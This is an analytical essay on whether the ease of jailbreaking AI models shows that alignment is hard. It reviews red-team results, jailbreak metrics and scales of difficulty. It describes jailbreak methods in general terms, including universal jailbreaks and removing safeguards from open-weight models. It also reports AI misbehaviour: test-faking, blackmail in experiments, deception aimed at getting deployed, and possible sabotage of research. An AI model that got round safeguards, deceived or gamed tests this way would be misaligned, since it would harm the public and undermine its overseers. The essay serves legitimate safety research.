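# Whether the Ease of Breaking AI Models Is Evidence That Alignment Is Hard

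## The argument from easy jailbreaks to hard alignment

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards exist to prevent, such as explaining how to build a weapon. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Expert testers keep finding jailbreaks for the leading models, and some people conclude that alignment must be hard, especially for systems much more capable than today's. Others think jailbreaks have almost no bearing on the question. Judging each step of the inference requires some knowledge of how developers build chatbots and try to stop them from doing harm.

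### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input text into an output text. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network predicts the next word or word fragment in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

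A base model, which has only learned to continue human writing, can plausibly continue almost any text, including text nobody wants. Human writing contains insults, falsehoods and instructions for making bombs, so the model will produce them too. In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2023) describes GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, as having this problem.

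Developers therefore train the model again. They may show it examples of good answers, and they also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several answers to the same request and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly ranked kinds of answer more likely. Developers instruct the raters to favour answers that are accurate, helpful and inoffensive. The model's refusal to explain bomb-making is a tendency learned from this process rather than a rule written in code, so the developer has to hope that it extends to requests no rater ever saw. Bengio and colleagues call human approval a flawed proxy for good behaviour, partly because it also rewards flattery.

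Another technique is adversarial training, in which developers collect inputs that make the model fail and train it to handle them. They need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so they tend to lag behind the people who find new failures.

Developers add filters around the trained model. These are separate programs that screen what the user types, what the model writes, or the activity inside the network, and block whatever looks dangerous. A harmful request then has to get past several systems. Companies also watch accounts for signs of abuse and restrict who may use certain models. Together, these measures are called safeguards, and they sometimes block harmless requests. The AI company Anthropic knew this would happen when it released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately cautious safeguards.

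### Red teams and jailbreaks

A red team is a group of people, or a program, that tries to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Some red teams work inside AI companies, while others are independent, such as the one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, describes the daily work in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) as looking for new attacks, reporting them to the developer and helping to fix them. The institute has done this with OpenAI on GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its filters. Companies also pay outsiders who report a working attack.

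A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one works on only a few. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, gives "Do Anything Now" as an example of a universal jailbreak. In ChatGPT's early days, it worked on requests about cyberattacks, weapons and prohibited sexual content.

The distinction can have large consequences. Within days of the release of Claude Fable 5, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The Commerce Department still barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. It was the first time the government had used such powers on an AI model.

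The harm in that episode would have been misuse, in which a person intends the damage and uses the AI to cause it. Misalignment means that an AI pursues something its developers did not intend. Governments worry about jailbreaks mainly because of misuse, but in the argument from jailbreaks they serve as evidence about misalignment.

### What people mean by "alignment"

Dung calls a system aligned with its designers if it tries to do what they want. This definition separates alignment from ability and from control. A chess program that loses to mediocre opponents is bad at chess, but that doesn't make it misaligned. A developer can also constrain a system whose goals are wrong, just as I can force a person to do what I want even if they share none of my goals. For example, a filter that blocks a model's answer makes the product safer without changing the model.

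Alignment in this sense need not be good for anyone but the designer. Dung separates this technical problem from the ethical one of choosing whose values an AI should serve, and notes that a system faithfully aligned with malicious designers could do great harm. *The technical alignment problem*, part of an introductory series on the safety of brain-like AI, gives a similar definition that is "deliberately agnostic" about the motivations designers choose. Other researchers include their preferred aim in the definition, for instance that the AI should always be trying to do what its human supervisor wants at that moment. In the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, the intentions and values may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Whether a jailbroken model counts as aligned therefore depends on the definition. A model that helps a user plan a cyberattack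 is doing what the user wants, but against the developer's intentions and at society's expense.

Machine-learning researchers often use "aligned" even more loosely, for any model that has been through safety training. In this usage, alignment concerns a model's behavior in typical use, while resistance to targeted manipulation is a matter of security. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) can therefore report without contradiction that "even strongly aligned models" produce harmful outputs under attack. The word also appears in advertising. OpenAI billed GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had worried about something like this. In a passage quoted by Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, he feared that the public would come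 to equate alignment with "making AI systems inoffensive".

### The four premises

With alignment in the technical sense, as a match between what a system pursues and what its developers intend, the argument runs as follows.

1. People can make deployed models produce harmful output with little effort.
2. The developers of those models tried hard to prevent this.
3. So the developers failed to align the models.
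4. The cause of that failure will persist in advanced systems.

Conclusion: aligning advanced systems is hard.

An advanced system here is an AI at or above the level of the best human experts that acts with little supervision.

The first premise, that AI models are easy to break, contains two empirical claims. The claim that models can be broken is well supported, since Davies reported in December 2025 that every frontier model remained vulnerable. The claim that breaking them takes little effort could be true of some models and false of others.

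The argument depends on premise 2. Harmful output from a model released with no safeguards would show only that the company had not tried to prevent it, whereas harmful output despite real effort is some evidence of how hard prevention is. Dung gives a reason to think OpenAI's effort was real, since ChatGPT's offensive output could damage the company's reputation and a more truthful product would have more commercial uses.

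Premise 3 is an inference from what a model produced to what it was pursuing. Someone could accept the first two premises but reject this one by arguing that the attacker exploited a weakness in the model's judgement or in the filters around it. Premise 4 then extends the result to systems that do not yet exist. Justifying that step requires knowing why the failure occurred and having some reason to expect the cause to persist as models become more capable and training methods change. The conclusion also doesn't specify whether "hard" means expensive, slow, or unachievable in the time available.

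### Who argues this way

An essayist who had followed debates about AI risk for years made this argument as early as December 2022, the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while users were still trading examples of outputs that OpenAI had tried to prevent. The essay began with an earlier experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. Halving the failure rate took about six thousand examples of failure, and clever testers could still get round the training. OpenAI had since put far more effort into the same basic method, human feedback, and ChatGPT had failed in the same way. The essayist thought it mattered that capable people had applied their best technique to a goal they badly wanted and had missed it, but cared little about offensive chatbots themselves.

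The essay gave several reasons for extending the argument to advanced systems. The people working on the technique admitted that they had no better method for AIs that might one day run vital infrastructure. Greater intelligence also seemed unlikely to fix the problem, since ChatGPT could explain quite well what its rules required and then break them. A more intelligent system might behave well under observation and badly later, in which case training on its visible mistakes would not correct the later behavior.

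The essayist also conceded that OpenAI might well use patches to reach the ordinary standard of computer security, where an intelligence agency and a few obsessives can break in and everyone else uses the product as intended. The essayist thought this would be enough for the next few products, but would fail once a single error could be disastrous or an AI had learned to hide its misbehaviour. The early jailbreaks supported the claim that the method was unreliable. But ChatGPT failed openly, and the essayist thought it too simple to do anything else, so the fear of a deceptive AI had to rest on other arguments.

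Dung makes a more careful version of the argument in a peer-reviewed philosophy journal. Dung first argues that ChatGPT's bad outputs were not due to a lack of ability, because completing a text without racial prejudice is no harder than many things the model did well. Dung then draws general lessons from this case and from a game-playing agent that circled endlessly to collect points when its designers wanted it to win a boat race. The lessons are that misalignment can be hard to predict and fix, that it occurs under different training methods, and that some degree of it is the default result of machine learning. Dung expects more capable systems to be even harder to align. Two examples are limited support for such broad lessons, and Dung grants that other cases might show different features. An optimist could cite another of Dung's lessons, which is that misaligned systems tend to be less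 useful, so developers have a commercial reason to fix them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates halting the race to superintelligence, makes the argument in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo for a wider audience. The memo counts jailbreaks among the "clear early indicators that this technology is very difficult to control". MIRI states that people can jailbreak all AIs to date "with just a few words", often within hours of a model's release. It infers that a chatbot's friendly manner is not evidence that the underlying model is friendly. To support premise 4, MIRI argues that automated processes "grow" models that engineers do not understand, so engineers can only patch one symptom at a time by trial and error. It also cites a 2023 statement by OpenAI researchers that existing alignment techniques depend on human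 supervision and would not scale to superintelligence.

The memo's long list of problems includes jailbreaks, but also chatbots that fed users' delusions, models that resorted to blackmail in experiments, and coding assistants that faked tests, so MIRI's case does not depend on jailbreaks. Unlike most of the other items, the claim about jailbreaks has no reference, and "a few words" fits the chatbots of 2022 better than the models of 2026, some of which have resisted expert red teams for hours.

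Shorter versions of this argument are common. *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026), an opinion piece in Chicago Policy Review, compares AI companies' repairs to patching holes in a dam that is about to burst, citing the ease of jailbreaking as a reason. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a February 2026 post, uses the same evidence to argue against the view that capable models trained on human text acquire acceptable values without special difficulty.

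### Two opposed reactions

People often take jailbreaks as proof that alignment is hard. *What is "jailbreaking" a large language model (LLM)?*, a beginner's text on the website AISafety.info, calls them "a good illustration of AI alignment being hard". On this view, getting a model to refuse plainly harmful requests is about as easy as alignment tasks get, since developers have every incentive to succeed and can test the result as often as they like. If they cannot do that, they have little chance of instilling subtler aims in a system that is harder to test. The text adds that stopping jailbreaks would not be enough to align future AIs, which might have other kinds of problems.

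Other people have the opposite reaction and consider jailbreaks irrelevant. A jailbreak requires a person who wants harmful output and works to get it, whereas the fear about advanced AI is that it will do harm nobody asked for. They see jailbreaks as a problem of security, or of what companies allow their products to say, and expect the model to keep doing what its developers want when nobody is attacking it. Optimists about alignment still see some need to address jailbreaks. The essay *AI is centralizing by default; let’s not make it worse* argues that AIs will be very controllable, partly because researchers can study the control of AIs openly and with better tools than anyone has for controlling people. Jailbreaks are the first of five counterarguments it sets out to answer.

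## How easily deployed models are broken

Sources disagree about how hard it is to break a deployed model. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article from May 2026, calls fooling AI systems "almost trivial" and reports that researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 of them with one method. Four months earlier, attackers had spent more than 1,700 hours on a set of Anthropic's filters without finding a universal jailbreak. The Italian result makes premise 1, that people can make deployed models produce harmful output with little effort, look obviously true, while Anthropic's makes it look doubtful. But the two tests counted different things as success, and many disagreements about premise 1 arise for the same reason.

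### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies compared two models released six months apart. The older one took about 10 minutes because an already public attack worked on it, while the newer one took more than seven hours. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, both tests used requests about biological misuse, and the testers had to invent a new attack to break the newer model. The institute estimates that the newer model took about 40 times as much expert effort and expects that a novice would have needed far longer.

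That is a large improvement for half a year. The newer model still failed, however, like every other system the institute had tested.

The same model can be hard to break on one subject and easy on another. On one model, the testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes to get help with other harmful subjects. Companies build some filters to catch only one kind of misuse. UK AISI also suggests that subjects with few innocent uses are easier to defend, since a strict filter blocks fewer legitimate requests. Even within a guarded subject, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Davies thinks this unevenness explains much of the public confusion when a company reports that its new model is robust and users soon post toxic output from it.

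How hard a model is to break also varies by company. The experts took about 30 minutes to break the safeguards against biological misuse on one company's recent model, and about five hours on another's. UK AISI attributes such gaps mainly to how much a company invests in its defences, and has found that more capable models aren't reliably harder to break.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are especially easy to break. Users can run them without the company's filters and easily remove the tendency to refuse, and the company cannot fix a copy on somebody else's computer. According to a summary of Davies's talk, they are about 15 times easier to break than closed systems. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told the New York Times that removing the safeguards had been very complicated a year before and that "now you can just do it from your phone". But UK AISI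 broke the less well defended closed models about as quickly as open-weight ones.

Davies calls the time to a first break a "pretty rough metric". One reason for caution is luck, since each published figure seems to come from one search by one team. If a jailbreak is equally likely to be found in any minute of work, model A would take at least ten times as long to break as an equally robust model B about one time in eleven. The gap between 30 minutes and five hours is therefore only moderate evidence that one company's defences are better. Luck would produce a fortyfold gap only about one time in forty, and the need for a new attack is further evidence that the later model was stronger.

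The figures also depend on how much access the testers have. When the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, variants of the model with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. The company also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack others separately. A criminal has none of these advantages and may lose their account partway through the attack. But the institute has a small team, while a popular chatbot has many users, and only one of them has to find a jailbreak and post it. The 10-minute result came from a public jailbreak of this kind.

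### Results from 2026

Anthropic's January 2026 test produced the best result for defenders. According to CNAS, red teams spent over 1,700 hours on Anthropic's defences and made 198,000 attempts. They found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one, which was a first for the company's methods. The attempts averaged nearly two a minute, so many must have been brief, and the hours are easier to compare with the institute's results. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a steady random rate, finding none in 1,700 hours would make a rate above about one in 570 hours unlikely, at the 95% confidence level. That is far longer than the institute's seven hours. But the calculation applies only to the people and methods in that test, and a better method could suddenly change the rate.

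According to CNAS, this happened within weeks. In February 2026, the institute developed an automated method for attacking closed models, which CNAS describes as the start of a new era of easier jailbreaks. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The technology site The Decoder reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

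Breaking Claude Fable 5 in June did not take the institute much longer. It found a jailbreak that worked for a single question and answer in hours, and extended it to long agent tasks in days. GPT-5.6 followed in July. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), in which OpenAI describes how the model was tested, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in each of several rounds of testing, often within hours. The institute again had a view of the safeguards that real attackers lack. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak before the release, but the institute expected that more testing would turn up similar ones.

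Safeguards may have kept improving after 2025, even though the reported break time went from seven hours to six and then to "hours". The seven-hour result concerned biology, while most of the later ones concerned cyberattacks, where companies cannot block as much because people who defend computer networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The attackers also had better tools. Davies had noticed over two years that each advance by defenders led the institute's team to build more sophisticated attacks, and expected this to continue. A break time depends on the strength of both the attack and the defence, so a constant time is compatible with steady improvement in both, though it also means that the defenders have not pulled ahead.

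OpenAI's next model did better on some tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that four private red teams found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria, even though they were told which safeguard had blocked them. OpenAI's own searches, which also had access to the model's reasoning and internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI still thinks that any model built with deep learning probably has some universal jailbreaks, and says it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort to find them.

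### What the other numbers measure

Companies publish success rates more often than break times. The simplest success rate is the share of attack attempts that get a forbidden answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, refused 59% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. The success rate per attempt fell from 41% to 8.5%.

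This figure is for a single attempt, and an attacker can usually try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 41%, an attacker has a better than even chance after two attempts. At 8.5%, this takes eight attempts, and after fifty the chance is about 99%. The improvement is useful, especially if the company bans accounts after a few suspicious requests, but it would not stop a patient attacker who can keep opening new accounts.

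Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower. Someone who repeats a failed attack with small changes may fail every time, because the attempts share the same weakness. Someone who studies each refusal and adjusts may succeed much sooner than the formula predicts. OpenAI therefore also runs tests in which an automated attacker reacts to the model's answers over several turns. When the attacker is allowed *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them, so one lapse in a hundred attempts counts as failure. This score and the success rate per attempt can give very different impressions of the same model, even when both are correct.

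OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 included an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used over 700,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, or about 80 years for one chip. The best attack it found initially got past all the safeguards on 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. After repairs, it succeeded on none. That result applies only to one attack, so it doesn't show that the model had become unbreakable. According to the same document, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round.

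Fixed collections of attacks have a similar weakness. One of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra uses prompts that attack programs wrote specifically to get past earlier GPT models. The earlier models were bound to do worse on it, as OpenAI acknowledges, and their scores do not reflect how they perform in ordinary use. A new model may also have merely learned to recognise its training examples. To check for this, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attack program that had supplied no training data, and Astra refused at high rates on these tests. But the tests leave out the filters, so they measure only one layer of the product.

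### When an answer counts as harmful

Every success rate also depends on how the answers are judged. With thousands of answers to mark, researchers usually use other AI models as judges, and the judges' settings affect the result. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft jailbreak test from MLCommons, an organisation that develops industry benchmarks. The test builds on a safety benchmark whose designers set the judges to avoid passing harmful answers as safe, which makes the judges more likely to mark harmless answers as harmful. A study with more lenient judges would report fewer jailbreaks for the same answers.

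Goel and colleagues isolate the effect of an attack by putting the same requests to a model with and without known jailbreaks and using the same judges both times. They report the drop in the share of acceptable answers, which they call the resilience gap. If a model answers 95% of plain requests acceptably and 75% of the same requests under attack, its gap is 20 percentage points. Models sometimes give harmful answers to plain requests, so reporting only the 25% failure rate under attack would attribute some failures to the jailbreak that would have happened anyway. The underlying benchmark covers only single questions in English. The attacks are already public, so the results show how well a model resists known attacks but give little indication of how it would fare against a specialist who invents a new one.

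Without such controls, people can disagree about whether a jailbreak took place, and a strict definition obviously favors companies over hackers. Shortly after the release of Claude Fable 5, a hacker announced that they had jailbroken it with prompts alone. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

The definition of a universal jailbreak can also change between documents from the same company. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's private red teams counted a jailbreak as universal, at least as a first test, if it produced forbidden output on several examples. For GPT-6 Astra, the jailbreak also had to leave the model able to do the relevant work, which OpenAI checked for cyberattacks with a benchmark of software exploits. The stricter criteria, as well as the safeguards, may therefore help explain the absence of qualifying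 jailbreaks in Astra. OpenAI warns that its safety scores are generally not comparable across system cards because it keeps changing its policies, test questions and grading programs.

A model that complies with a request for a weapon design might produce nonsense, and a judge that checks only for refusals would count this as a success for the attacker. UK AISI warns in its report that compliance may not indicate risk, because the compliance rate does not measure whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. SecureBio, which tested Astra's biology safeguards, had earlier noted that answers other than refusals can vary greatly in how dangerous they are.

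Evidence suggests, though, that the strongest attacks leave the quality of a model's answers largely intact. The institute's universal jailbreaks drew out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. OpenAI tested this directly by running its best automated jailbreak on GPT-5.6 with the blocking turned off. The model completed 83.0% of the cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. These results may not hold for every jailbreak that circulates online.

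After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The scale separates factors that a success rate combines: how far the output takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task the technique works on, how easily someone could obtain the technique, and how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack. Output that is often wrong lowers the rating, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good parts. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to find this flaw in December 2021, before anyone else could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

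This scale suits people who worry about misuse, but the usefulness of the answer matters less for the argument about alignment. If a model gives a confident but faulty recipe for a weapon, its training has failed just as much as if the recipe were correct, so a jailbreak that Anthropic would rate at zero could still support premise 1.

### What "easy" can fairly mean

Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs a company that tests AI systems, told the New York Times that determined people can get past the guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort". The effort needed depends on the model and the subject. Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model takes little skill. Basic, widely available tricks still work on some closed models, and an expert may need only minutes to break even a well-defended model on a subject that its developer did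 not prioritise.

Models are harder to break when the subject is biology or cyberattacks and the developer has invested heavily in safeguards. Specialists have needed hours or days to do it, often with inside knowledge of those safeguards. That is still little effort compared with the defence. OpenAI's private red teams tested GPT-5.6 for over a month, in addition to the 80 chip-years of automated search, but the institute kept finding universal jailbreaks within hours. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak that was hard to find, other people can use it without the discoverer's skill until the company fixes the fault.

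Premise 2 of the argument from jailbreaks says that the developers tried hard to prevent the output, but the quickest breaks tend to occur where they tried least. In one case from the New York Times article, a security firm found that a few plain sentences would get Claude to attack a computer network. The firm told Anthropic, but the loophole was still open weeks later. Closing it might have stopped companies from testing their own networks, so the ease of this attack may reflect a choice about what to allow as much as an inability to prevent it. Only breaks of well-defended models support both premises, and for those the argument has to say "with hours or days of expert effort" instead of "with little effort".

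## The difference between a demonstrated failure and a difficult problem

When testers break a well-defended model after days of work, they have demonstrated a failure. The argument from jailbreaks concludes that alignment is difficult, meaning that it would take a lot of work. But failure and difficulty often occur separately. A car may fail to start every morning because of a loose cable that is easily fixed, while a bridge may stand for years with a flaw that no engineer knows how to correct.

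### What "hard" can mean

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a 2023 post that proposes a scale for the problem, defines alignment difficulty as the complexity and effort required to make an AI system's behaviour, objectives and decisions conform with human values well enough to mitigate the risks from unaligned AI. The difficulty therefore depends on what counts as "well enough". By one standard in the post, a method must keep working however intelligent the system becomes. By a lower standard, it only has to work on systems capable enough to reduce the remaining risk, for example by doing safety research or improving defences against cyberattacks. The post cites the researcher Jan Leike and colleagues as holding the lower standard. They know of no method that scales indefinitely, but think they need only one that can align an AI able to automate alignment research. Someone with the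 higher standard could agree with them about every experiment so far and still consider the problem much harder.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and one of the best-known pessimists, sets a very low bar for success. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out some superhuman engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. When he calls alignment difficult in *AGI Ruin* (2022), he means that the field is not on course to manage even this with its current techniques. He also thinks that nearly all the difficulty lies in making disaster less than certain, and that reducing the risk from there to below 5% would probably take only slightly more effort.

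Getting a chatbot to refuse most plainly harmful requests seems fairly easy, and it seems harder to get it to refuse the small remainder that a determined attacker looks for. Average-case reliability is how a system behaves on typical inputs, and worst-case reliability is how it behaves on the worst input an opponent can find. A chatbot that handles a million ordinary questions properly but fails on one prompt that somebody spent a week constructing has excellent average-case reliability and poor worst-case reliability. It could therefore be hard to make a model safe in the worst case but not in the average case.

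A claim about difficulty also has to specify how useful the system must remain. Nobody can jailbreak a model that refuses every request, and building one is easy. Developers find it hard to block harmful requests while still answering harmless ones that resemble them.

People also treat "nobody has done it" as if it meant "it cannot be done". CNAS holds that every model is vulnerable in principle, because machine learning only approximates the boundary between what to refuse and what to answer, and no model generalises perfectly from its training data. In the same analysis, it holds that developers can make attacks very difficult in practice. These positions are consistent, since jailbreaks could become rare or expensive even if perfect resistance is impossible. Similarly, no software is immune to attack, but some programs are far more secure than others.

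### Steam engines, the Moon and P versus NP

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted the best-known comparison of alignment with other hard problems in a 2023 Twitter thread. His diagram marks five levels of difficulty: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Olah argued that because nobody knows where alignment falls on the diagram, researchers should keep extending the range of cases that safety methods can handle.

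*How hard a problem is alignment*, a post from early 2026, tries to quantify Olah's marks in person-years of work. The estimates are rough, and most came from asking AI models to research the history. Making steam engines reasonably safe took about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years between 1700 and 1900. Rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. Alignment and AI safety have so far received between 3,600 and 27,000, with a middle estimate of about 10,000.

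The author guesses that alignment is 10% to 20% complete. With the middle estimate of past work, this implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, which is more than steam-engine safety took and far less than Apollo did. The full range of estimates for past work gives a total of 18,000 to 270,000, and even that range depends on the guessed percentage. A jailbreak doesn't narrow the range, because models would still fail under attack whether the field had 20% or 80% of its work left.

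P versus NP fits badly on a scale of effort. Mathematicians have spent only about 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on it, less than engineers spent on making boilers safe. The author concludes that for problems harder than Apollo, Olah's scale measures how much a problem depends on a new idea that money and staff cannot reliably produce. Mathematicians have also proved that three approaches to P versus NP cannot succeed. Such a proof is much stronger evidence of difficulty than a record of failed attempts, because it rules out a whole class of methods, however much work goes into them. A jailbreak is closer to a failed attempt, since it shows that one model with one set of safeguards was not good enough.

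Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, uses Olah's diagram to explain why visible failures do not settle whether alignment is hard. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he says that if alignment required only training away behaviour problems that testers can easily detect, he would put it at the trivial or steam-engine level and would expect developers to succeed. His examples do not include jailbreaks, but many jailbreaks fit the description, because a tester can read the output and see that the model complied.

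Hubinger considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but still thinks alignment could be as hard as the Apollo program. The conditions that could make it that hard mostly haven't arisen yet. People can still check what today's models do, and developers have done little training on long real-world tasks, where gathering resources and influence would help a model score well. His pessimism therefore depends very little on the failures that red teams can demonstrate today.

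In the comments on Hubinger's post, an optimist argued that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it, as engineers do when a bridge falls. Hubinger answered that developers will probably use each model to help design the next. A misaligned model could sabotage that research and pass its own goals on to its successor, and the developers might not notice any failure they could learn from. They disagree about how many attempts developers can learn from, which a count of person-years doesn't measure. Even making steam engines safe would have been a frightening problem if engineers had needed to get the first boiler right.

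### Ten levels of difficulty

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* builds on Olah's thread but measures difficulty more specifically, by which technique would be enough to align a transformative AI (one powerful enough to change the world drastically).

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special, because models follow the commonsense meaning of their instructions |
| 2 | Human feedback, applied carefully in a wide range of situations |
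| 3 | Human feedback supplemented by feedback from AIs |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, in which AI tools help people supervise work they could not check unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants have helped to improve |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the processes inside the model |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance, because experiments would be useless or unsafe |
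| 9 | A new kind of AI that does not use deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

The steps between levels are uneven, and the author suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. After level 3, good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment, because a system that understands its situation may have learned to do whatever its graders approve of.

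Finding a jailbreak does little to show where alignment falls on the scale, because jailbreaks can occur at any of these levels. At level 1, the post lists misuse among the main remaining risks, so a model could be aligned by default and still help a criminal who got around its safeguards. At level 2, a jailbreak might mean that the developer gave too little feedback or gave it carelessly. At level 9, models would also have jailbreaks, along with much worse problems.

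The 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, defines difficulty more exactly, as how large and complex the training data and feedback must be for an AI of a given design to do a given set of tasks as intended. Alignment is easy if a much more capable system needs only a little more feedback, and hard if each gain in capability requires disproportionately more. A single failure shows that the feedback was insufficient for one system, but not how quickly the requirement grows with capability.

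The follow-up also explains why some demonstrations are weaker evidence than they seem. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, instructed OpenAI's o1-preview model to put a given goal above everything else. In one test, the model reasoned that it should choose the option that would get it deployed and pursue the goal afterwards. The follow-up says this proves such behaviour is possible but is limited evidence of how hard it would be to prevent, since the testers set up the situation and left out many of the usual mitigations. The same reservation applies to red-team exercises in which a company switches off some of its safeguards. These exercises may be a sensible way to find faults, but they don't test the company's full effort to prevent failures.

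### Four claims that one example can suggest

A published jailbreak can leave readers believing any of these claims:

1. There is an input that makes the model fail.
2. Such inputs are common, or cheap to find.
3. The failures matter.
4. Removing the fault would take a great deal of work.

A successful jailbreak proves only that some input makes the model fail. Any further claim about the failure needs its own evidence. The argument that jailbreaks show alignment is hard depends on one such claim, that the fault takes a lot of work to remove.

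Showing that failing inputs are common requires counting them or measuring how hard they are to find. Both measures can change a great deal while failing inputs continue to exist. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security firm 0DIN tried its collection of known jailbreaks on three of Anthropic's models. It found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5. All three models had jailbreaks, but the newest resisted more than nine tenths of those that had worked on Opus 4.7. The number for Fable 5 is a minimum, because the model went offline before 0DIN had finished testing. Old techniques may also stop working faster than new ones appear, in which case the drop overstates the improvement against new attacks.

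Whether a failure matters for misuse depends on what someone could do with the output. But even a harmless failure can be evidence that alignment is difficult if the developer tried hard to prevent it.

Software engineers have long known that finding a fault in a system is different from judging the system. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1969 that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. People usually quote this as a warning against trusting a program because it has passed its tests, but finding a bug also establishes little about the program as a whole. The cause might be a typing error or a mistake in the whole design, and a tester who sees only the crash often can't tell which.

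Gary McGraw, a specialist in software security, calls automated security tests "badness-ometers", with readings that run from "deep trouble" to "who knows". A bad reading means that the software has serious faults, while the best possible reading means only that these tests found none. Jailbreak tests have the same limitation, so the months in which red teams failed to find a universal jailbreak did not prove that a model was secure. A bad reading also doesn't show how much work it would take to fix the faults.

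### Work needed and work spent

A little notation makes the gap exact. Let D be the work needed to reach a stated level of reliability with the methods a developer is using, and let W be the work the developer has spent on reaching it. If the model falls short of that level, then

D > W.

The failure doesn't show how much larger D is. The developer might have needed one more afternoon or a thousand times the effort, or the methods might never reach the goal. Whether a jailbreak counts as a failure also depends on the stated level. A single jailbreak proves that the developer has not reached the goal if the goal was a model with no jailbreaks at all, but one that took an expert a week to find is compatible with complete success if the goal was to make finding one take an expert at least a day.

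A failure shows that the problem takes at least as much effort to solve as the developer has put in, so it is stronger evidence of difficulty when the developer has put in more. This is why the argument includes Premise 2, that developers tried hard to prevent the output.

Developers do not try equally hard everywhere. The model that lasted five hours on biological misuse lasted only 10 minutes on other subjects, which Davies attributes to the company's dedicated investment in biological safeguards. The ten-minute break shows that the problem takes more than a little work to solve, which could be true of an easy problem. Similarly, a user who gets offensive jokes out of a chatbot has probably found something its developer put little effort into preventing. The five-hour break is much better evidence that the problem is hard, even though it looks less dramatic.

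Davies has further evidence that investment is the main cause. The institute and the company Gray Swan AI ran a competition in which people attacked many models in a range of situations, and the organisers compared each model's resistance with its score on a difficult science test. More capable models did slightly better, but the differences were small compared with the improvements companies had made through separate filters and extra training. Davies had seen no evidence that progress came mainly from smarter models recognising attempts to misuse them and refusing, which some people had once expected them to do.

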